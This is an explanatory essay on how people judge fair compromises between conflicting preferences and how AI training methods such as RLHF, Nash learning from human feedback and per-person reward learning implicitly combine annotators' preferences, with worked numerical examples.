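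These results don't show that people multiply the groups' outcomes, and Moore and colleagues don't claim that they do. The main scenarios use only the values 1, 51 and 101. With these values, ranking proposals by their product gives the same order as ranking them by the worst-off group, then the next worst-off, and so on. The main scenarios therefore can't distinguish the Nash product from a strict priority for the worst off. Moore and colleagues do report a strong preference for the product over a rule based only on the smallest outcome, but in the main scenarios those two rules differ only when the smallest outcomes tie.

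A sum with a penalty for inequality fits people's judgments just as well as the product does. If we take 70% of the average outcome and subtract 30% of the average gap between groups, the equal proposal scores 35.7 and the unequal one 27.4. With a weight of 20% or 30% on inequality, this rule never conflicted with the product in any of the main scenarios that Moore and colleagues reanalysed. With other weights the two rules conflicted, and people preferred the proposal with the higher product.

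Participants might even have been adding utilities. The survey gave amounts of money, time or life, and a person's utility may not rise in proportion to the amount. If utility is the square root of the amount, as it was for the cautious Ben, the equal proposal has a total utility of 21.4 and the unequal one 21.1.

The survey also did not test relative utilitarianism. People rejected a sum of dollars, days, minutes or years that counted every group's units equally, whereas relative utilitarianism first scales each group's outcomes from worst to best. Suppose the third proposal gives the groups $51, $1 and $1. Group 1's outcomes then span $50 and the other groups' span $100. After scaling, the unequal proposal scores 0 + 1 + 1 and the equal one scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5, so they tie at 2.

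To estimate how often the choice of rule would matter in practice, Moore and colleagues searched three existing datasets for cases where the rules disagree. They found 1,521 among 98,694 cases in the first, 3 among 291 in the second and 89 among 12,600 in the third, which they describe as ballpark figures. The third dataset comes from a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save. For one set of five countries, the sum gives top priority to saving more lives, while the product gives it to saving humans over pets.

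### Language models as judges of compromise

The table's GPT-4 is OpenAI's June 2023 version. For GPT-4, the researchers replaced the charts with a written description of how to calculate the area or the volume. In the clashes, it never chose the sum's proposal, so it was more one-sided than people. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, behaved much like GPT-4, while OpenAI's older davinci-002 did no better than chance.

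Moore and colleagues find an important misalignment in the easier cases, where the two rules agree. GPT-4 could usually identify the largest area or volume when asked directly, but it often failed to pick the same proposal when asked for the best compromise. The gap between GPT-4 and people depended on the aid, however. GPT-4 did about as well as people without an aid (40% against 42%) and in the volume condition. It fell far behind when people had the area chart, but the paragraph of arithmetic it received instead may be a poorer aid than a picture.

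A peer-reviewed summary of the work appeared as Moore, Levine and Choi (2024), *Perceptions of Compromise*, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer models or with people outside the United States. In a related study, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) had several models divide resources and found that their divisions didn't match what people prefer. The models also failed to use money to even out an unequal division. Some answered very differently when choosing from a menu than when proposing a division themselves, so the good results on Moore and colleagues' multiple-choice clashes may not carry over to an assistant that drafts its own policies.

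Discussion among models can shift their answers too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models accepted harming someone for the greater good more readily when they deliberated in pairs or threes than when they answered alone. This is a different question from how to add up preferences, but a designer who has several models debate a compromise should expect the debate to change the result.

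### The same numbers as needs, tastes or beliefs

The Nash solution tossed a coin for the painkiller because it couldn't tell Ben's agony from Ana's headache. People do make such distinctions, even when the numbers are identical. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked how Jones and Smith should share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and gave different respondents different stories:

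- **Needs:** Jones's body gets 100 mg of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 mg from either fruit. The vitamin is all they care about.
- **Tastes:** Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.
- **Beliefs:** Jones thinks a grapefruit contains 100 mg of the vitamin and an avocado none. Smith thinks each contains 50 mg. Nobody knows the truth.

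Avocados are useless to Jones, so the division depends mainly on how many grapefruit he gets. If he gets x and Smith gets everything else, Jones has 100x units and Smith has 1,200 − 50x. With no fruit as the baseline, the Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution gives Jones 8 grapefruit, leaving both with 800 units. The Nash solution, the plain sum and relative utilitarianism all give him 12, leaving him with 1,200 units and Smith with 600.

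Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, who found the question at the end of their entrance examination. The table also includes versions in which Smith's figure is 20 instead of 50. A dash means the division wasn't on the list.

| Jones gets | Needs, 50 | Needs, 20 | Tastes, 50 | Tastes, 20 | Beliefs, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit | 8% | 4% | 9% | 12% | 34% |
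| 4 grapefruit | – | **82%** | – | 6% | – |
| 6 grapefruit | 0% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | **82%** | 7% | 28% | 28% | **51%** |
| 9 grapefruit | 8% | – | 24% | – | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 2% | 3% | **35%** | **47%** | 7% |

The responses in the first column fit KS much better than Nash. But when Smith's body absorbs less of the vitamin, KS still gives Jones 8 grapefruit, because rescaling Smith's utilities doesn't affect its solution. Only 7% of respondents chose that division. The great majority cut Jones to 4 so that both men got 400 mg, which equalised milligrams rather than fractions of each man's best outcome.

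Respondents' support for equal doses had limits. In a version where Smith absorbs only 9.1 mg from each fruit, equal doses would leave both men with about 200 mg, and support for that division fell to 38%. Respondents were also much less willing to compensate Smith for his tastes. When his liking for fruit dropped, only 6% gave him more.

People can also treat two cases of need differently when the utilities are the same. In another version, Jones needs the vitamin in grapefruit but must eat half an avocado with each one to absorb it, and Smith needs only a vitamin found in avocados. The feasible set is the same as in the first version, so a rule based only on utilities must give the same result in both. Yet the share of respondents who chose 800 units each fell from 82% to 37%, and the share who chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith rose from 2% to 38%. Perhaps people disliked the waste,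 since the equal division now leaves four grapefruit that neither can use.

### Bargaining for real money

Those respondents had nothing at stake. In 1974, Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining*, sat pairs of students across a table and let them keep whatever they could agree to share. There were ten pairs in each of three conditions:

| What the pair divides | Nash predicts | KS predicts | All ten pairs chose |
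|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| $1, but the first player may get at most 60¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 37.5¢, 62.5¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| 60 chips, worth 2¢ each to the first player and 1¢ to the second | 60¢, 30¢ | 60¢, 30¢ | 40¢, 40¢ |

The predictions treat each cent as equally valuable. The second condition directly tests independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) against KS's monotonicity axiom, and the results favoured IIA every time. Relative utilitarianism also fails this test. Capping the first player's money narrows his range, so relative utilitarianism gives each of his cents more weight and would award him the full 60.

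The result of the third condition contradicted both bargaining rules, which are scale invariant and so predict that the players would still take 30 chips each. The players instead split the money equally, although this gave them 80 cents in total and an even split of the chips would have given them 90. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare utilities across persons whenever they can, which was easy here because the payoffs were in cents.

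A larger experiment by Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, supports the same conclusion. They gave 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo imaginary chicken farms, and pairs had five minutes to divide 150 hens whose eggs earned real money. The 12 treatments varied how many eggs each person's hens laid, how heavily production was taxed, and how many hens each person got without a deal. Nash and KS both predicted the results poorly, and the most common agreement gave both people equal money.

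The results supported Pareto optimality, symmetry, IIA and monotonicity. These four axioms can't all hold alongside scale invariance, which the participants gave up. They were able to do this because they saw both people's earnings in the same currency.

The disagreement point also mattered less than it does in the formulas. Suppose Ana and Ben have a dollar to divide, and Ana gets 70 cents if they fail to agree while Ben gets nothing. Nash and KS both give Ana 85 cents. On average, the agreements were closest to a rule called "deal-me-out", which splits the money equally unless that would leave someone worse off than no deal. That person then gets exactly what they would have had without a deal, so Ana gets 70 cents. A significant fraction of real pairs split the money equally even when this left one person with up to 44% less than they would have had without a deal, but such agreements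 were rare when the loss was 62% or more.

### What the answers are evidence for

All these experiments gave people amounts they could compare. The health survey used the same unit for every group, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents could see how much of the vitamin each man would get from each division. Participants had to decide how to combine the amounts, but almost never how to put them on a common scale. Ana and Ben have only utilities for A, M and B, with no cents or milligrams to equalise. Someone who saw these utilities in a table and chose the KS lottery because it gives Ana and Ben 0.56 each might be treating numbers on an arbitrary scale as if they were amounts of money.

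The wording of the question matters too, because "best compromise" suggests that everybody should get something. People might answer differently if asked which proposal would do the most good. The bargaining experiments instead measure what two people will settle for when either can walk away.

Such evidence is useful to a designer who needs users to accept an assistant's decisions, because a rule that four people in five find unjust will be hard to keep in place. It is disputed whether people's judgements are also evidence about what *is* just. Yaari and Bar-Hillel think they are. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we revise principles and judgements until they fit together, and they allow that a good enough theory may eventually overrule some judgements. Ronzoni and Valentini also give intuitions a "substantive, but controlled" role in justifying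 principles. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* starts from the problem that philosophers need intuitions but have evidence that biases heavily influence them.

The beliefs version of the fruit problem is a good reason for caution. About half of the respondents gave Jones 8 grapefruit, many of them because each man would then believe he was getting 800 mg. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also gave the problem to 44 economists and economics graduate students, who had several weeks to think it over, and more than half chose the same answer. But Jones and Smith can't both be right about the fruit. If one of them is right, he gets 800 mg and the other gets 400.

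## How do AI systems combine people's preferences?

People whose feedback trains a chatbot see two answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train one system for everyone, so the training method must weigh one person's preferences against another's, even if its designers never thought about how.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

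1. People compare pairs of answers that a language model has written. The training data records which answer won, but usually leaves out who chose it.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a number. Answers that win more often get higher numbers.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers with high rewards, while limiting how far it can move from its earlier behaviour.

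Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the fitted reward describes a "mythical user" whose utilities best explain everyone's choices at once.

### What a reward measures

Step 2 needs a formula that connects choices with utilities. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which people usually pick the option they like better but sometimes pick the other:

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

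The number β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and as β grows, mistakes become rare.

If we fit this model to one person's choices with β set to 1, the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks the first over the second. An answer she picks 73% of the time gets a reward 1 unit higher than the alternative's, and one she picks 99% of the time gets a reward 4.6 units higher. So the rewards have a unit, unlike utilities from gambles, but it comes from the randomness in her choices.

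Suppose Ana picks A over B 99% of the time, and Ben picks B over A 73% of the time. The model estimates that her preference is 4.6 times as strong as his. She may care more, or he may be tired and clicking too fast. The data would look the same in both cases, so the model can overestimate how much more Ana cares because she chooses more consistently.

Pooling has the same problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each make half of the pairwise comparisons between A, M and B, and each pair comes up equally often. As before, the utilities of A, M and B are 1, 0.9 and 0 for Ana, and 0, 0.3 and 1 for Ben. The table shows the share of its comparisons that each policy wins.

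| How they choose | A | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always pick the policy they prefer | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Both pick their favourite over their least favourite 99% of the time | 45.4% | **55.2%** | 49.4% |
| Ana does so 99% of the time, Ben only 73% | **57.4%** | 56.9% | 35.6% |

When neither Ana nor Ben makes mistakes, their choices cancel out on every pair, so the data don't show that M is a good compromise. The data are more informative when they do make mistakes. In the second row, Ana picks A over M only 61% of the time because she likes both, while Ben picks M over A 80% of the time, so M wins 59% of its comparisons with A. In the third row, Ben's preferences are the same, but his carelessness makes A the overall winner.

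These shares determine how the reward model ranks the policies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the fitted rewards rank options by their average chance of winning a comparison. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats on each ballot.

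Under a Borda count, a mild preference shared by many people can outweigh an urgent need of a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones badly.

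*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a formula that helps locate such harm. The formula calculates how total welfare would change if one person gave slightly more feedback on one question. It multiplies the gap between that person's choices and the pooled model's predictions by how much welfare depends on that question. Both numbers are high for the low-income students' answers about the grant.

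The Borda result depends on how developers collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them, so these technical decisions can change the voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that RLHF follows majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each pair. It also cites Hollender and Kraiczy, who showed that reweighting the comparisons during fitting can guarantee majority consistency and Pareto optimality.

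### How far pooled training falls short

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with distortion, the worst-case ratio of best to achieved average utility that researchers also use for voting rules. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

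even with unlimited users. If people pick the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

The proof uses a population whose choices don't reveal which answer is best. In this example, β = 4.6, and 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority almost always choose the special answer, while the majority choose against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects balance, so every answer wins half of its comparisons with every other. No method can therefore find the special answer except by luck, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

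If training can move the model any distance from its earlier behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this limit, or about 5.5. But step 3 normally keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

This example puts numbers into a construction by Gölz and colleagues. Of 100 users, 96 value a detailed answer at 1, a brief one at 0.22 and a joke at 0. The other four value the joke at 1 and the other two answers at 0.

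1. Nearly all comparisons involve the detailed answer. The joke beats it 4.9% of the time, thanks to the four, and the brief answer beats it 4.6% of the time.
2. If fewer than about one comparison in 250 is between the joke and the brief answer, the joke gets the higher reward of the two.
3. The original model almost never wrote detailed answers, and training may not change it enough to make them common.
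4. Training therefore moves the model towards the joke, with an average utility of 0.04. The brief answer would have given 0.21.

Every user in this example answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The loss comes from fitting a single reward to people who disagree, using data concentrated on an answer that the AI system can hardly ever give.

These bounds don't establish whether the average is worth maximising. Giving everyone the same β determines how their utilities compare, because it treats two preferences as equally strong whenever people act on them equally reliably. If Ben is careless, as in the third row of the table, the "average utility" the method is meant to recover is itself wrongly weighted.

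### Nash learning is not Nash bargaining

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches the lower limit on distortion exactly, with or without the restriction in step 3. "Nash" here refers to Nash equilibrium, where no player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone, and not to Nash bargaining, which multiplies people's gains.

In the game, two copies of the AI system each propose a policy, and a copy scores when people prefer an answer from its policy to one from the other's. The people who gave the feedback only supply the scores. The developers use an equilibrium strategy, one that no rival policy beats more than half the time. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as "non-domination".

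For Ana and Ben, Nash bargaining chooses M with a probability of 5/7, while NLHF picks M for certain in the second row of the table and A for certain in the third. In the first row, every pair ties, so every policy and every lottery is an NLHF equilibrium, including one that gives Ben nothing. NLHF has no disagreement point, and a large enough majority determines its choice. If a hundred people shared Ana's preferences, it would pick A.

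### Learning each person's reward separately

To apply a rule like Nash bargaining, a designer has to know which party holds each preference. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, fit a separate reward for each party and then choose a single policy for all of them. To reduce the amount of data needed, they assume that a few underlying features explain all the parties' rewards. Because the estimated rewards are uncertain, they judge each policy by unfavourable estimates that still fit the data. Their main results bound how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one under each of three rules, which maximise the sum of rewards, the Nash product, or the reward of the worst-off party.

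In their opening example, half the population values three options at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons tie, so a single reward model may settle on either extreme. With separate rewards, the Nash product and the worst-off rule both select the middle option, which is worth 1/2 to each side. The sum is 1 for every option, so it doesn't help. (A coin flip between the extremes also gives each side 1/2 on average, so it would tie with the compromise if the rule compared expected rewards.)

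Separate rewards for each person are still in the units that the Bradley–Terry model gives them. Suppose Ana chooses her best policy over her worst 99% of the time, Ben does so 73% of the time, and we set each person's worst policy to 0. Ana's rewards for A, M and B are then 4.6, 4.1 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.3 and 1. The last two columns show their true utilities on the 0–1 scale.

| Rule applied to the learned rewards | Choice | Ana | Ben |
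|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off person | M 21%, B 79% | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Highest Nash product | M 71%, B 29% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Scale from 0 to 1, then highest sum | M | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Scale from 0 to 1, then help the worst-off | M 62.5%, B 37.5% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Ben's carelessness hurts him badly under the plain sum but helps him a great deal under the worst-off rule, because his small rewards make him look worse off. The other three rules, the last of which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, give the same results as if he were careful.

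This is a practical reason to prefer scale-invariant rules when the data consist of clicks. But comparisons determine only the *differences* between rewards, so adding 10 to all of Ben's rewards changes none of his predicted choices. It does change the Nash product, so the designer needs some other basis for choosing the zero point. Zhong and colleagues set each side's worst option to 0 in their example. They also take the list of parties and their weights as given.

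*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives each person's utilities a standard size instead of relying on noise. Participants compared outcomes for a whole system of allocating donor hearts, covering goals such as fewer deaths on the waiting list, longer survival after surgery and equity. About 40 comparisons per participant were enough to estimate the weight that person put on each goal. The researchers combined the results into one utility function and optimised an allocation policy for it. Measured by that function, current US policy achieves 66% of what was possible in hindsight, and the new policy 95%.

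These percentages show that the optimisation worked, but not that the combined function treated participants fairly. Zilberstein and colleagues standardise each person's weights so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The two conventions are equivalent for one person, but not when we add people's utilities. Someone who cares only about waiting-list deaths has a weight of 1 under both. Someone who cares equally about four goals has weights of 0.25 under the first and 0.5 under the second, so using the second doubles her influence. Neither convention uses a disagreement point.

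Another option is to let a system respond differently to people according to the groups they belong to, which may overlap. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this. In theory, the method guarantees every group the distortion limit that NLHF guarantees only for the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favourite answer, and the limit on retraining allows the system to give it, the group's distortion can approach 1.

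They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other people's ratings for evaluation. Distortion here is the average rating of the best single lottery for a group, divided by the average rating the group actually gets:

| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
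| Group-based method | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| The same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The ratings in the last column are weaker evidence about people because they come from a language model that rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. In the coffee study, the worst-off group did better under random choice than under either method that learned a single policy for everyone. Both methods raised average welfare but made several subgroups worse off.

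The researchers treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, which assumes that two people who give a coffee the same score like it equally. They also chose the groups partly by judgement, after looking at a sample of the data. The method is most useful when people can have different coffees, but Ana and Ben have to live under one policy, so telling them apart doesn't remove their conflict.

### When people disagree about the facts

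So far, Ana and Ben have disagreed only about what they want. If they also disagree about what will happen, a weighted sum with fixed weights can leave both worse off in their own judgment. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows this with an example involving a cake.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide the cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and gives it to Bob if it looks green. Each of them expects

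0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

which is more than the 20 they would get from sharing.

No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice has more than two thirds of the total weight, the robot always gives her the cake, and if she has less than one third, it always gives Bob the cake. In between, they share it. At the boundaries, the robot may break ties by colour, but at least one of them still expects less than 27.

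Critch proved that a Pareto optimal policy must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, so she gets the cake. When people share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, so the policy maximises Harsanyi's sum.

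Small disagreements about probabilities can change a decision. In our example, the assistant prefers M to B as long as Ana's weight is more than 7/9 of Ben's. Suppose they start with equal weights, and the assistant observes something that Ana thought was 40% likely and Ben thought was 60% likely. Ana's weight falls to 2/3 of Ben's, so the assistant switches to B. It switches because Ben predicted the observation better, even if the observation had nothing to do with the household.

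This makes sense as the settlement of a bet. Critch has in mind nations or companies that might build rival systems if they can't agree to share one, and they are more likely to sign a contract that both sides expect to benefit from. To an outsider, though, the bet looks worse than sharing, because one side gets 30 and the other gets nothing whatever the colour, while sharing would have given them 40 in total. Both sides like the bet only because they disagree about the camera, and at most one of them can be right about it.

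*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) rejects agreement of this kind as a basis for a group decision. If a group had to follow every unanimous preference, however it arose, then by a theorem of Mongin's the group would usually have to copy one member's preferences entirely. Brandl therefore requires the group to follow unanimous preferences only where differences in belief play no part. Averaging everyone's probabilities and then applying relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets this requirement along with equal treatment, a version of Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant options, and some milder axioms.

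On the 0–1 scale, half a cake is worth 2/3 to each person. Sharing scores 4/3 and the bet scores 1, so the robot shares the cake even though both owners would rather bet.

The two approaches also differ in how they treat the person who predicts more accurately. In Brandl's, the robot starts with the average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs and then learns from what it sees, so its predictions move towards those of whoever has been more accurate, while the two people's wishes keep equal weight. Critch's rule also gives the more accurate person more influence over the robot's goals. Brandl's approach seems better for a household assistant, since being right about a camera doesn't entitle Alice to more cake. Its weakness is that the initial average counts an ignorant guess as much as an expert's estimate.

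Neither approach removes the earlier problems. Critch points out that ignoring one person completely is also Pareto optimal, so his theorem doesn't choose the starting weights. It also doesn't ensure that everyone does better than they would without an agreement. To single out a point on a straight edge of the feasible set, such as the Nash lottery between M and B, he suggests changing the utilities very slightly to curve the edge.

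### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) would have an AI act on what people would want if they were better informed, instead of what they want now. This could remove much of the problem with the cake, because better-informed people should disagree less about cameras. It might also remove some conflicts over values, for example if Ana discovered that she wanted A for a bad reason.

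The proposal doesn't supply weights for the conflicts that remain. Ana and Ben might know everything relevant about A, M and B and still have the same utilities as before. Under the proposal, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they conflict, but a strong wish of a small minority can counter a weak wish of a majority. To apply this, the AI has to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and extrapolated utilities lack a common unit, just as ordinary ones do. The proposal therefore still needs a normalisation or a bargaining rule, as well as a decision about whose wishes to include.

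### Gaming the feedback

Training on pooled preferences amounts to a voting rule, so it gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this incentive from known theorems about voting, so their result doesn't show how often annotators actually do so.

Ben can exploit it in the second row of the first table, where honest answers led to M. Under NLHF, he only has to stop making mistakes and always pick B over M and A, and M over A. B then wins 50.8% of its comparisons with M and 50.5% of those with A, so the method selects B for certain. Under RLHF, he also has to understate his preference for the compromise, M, by picking it over A 60% of the time instead of 80%. B then has the highest average. He has to judge this well, because if he picks M over A only half the time, A wins.

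One person among thousands of annotators has little influence, but an organised group could have much more. Keeping track of who said what doesn't solve the problem either. Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback, but a 2025 analysis they cite, by Kleine Buening and others, found that people can gain by lying under methods like Zhong's, and that encouraging honesty trades off against achieving high welfare. Cai and colleagues list several recent attempts to choose the weights so that people do best by reporting honestly. Critch leaves the problem unsolved for his own scheme, where people could also overstate how well they would do without an agreement or misreport what they believe.
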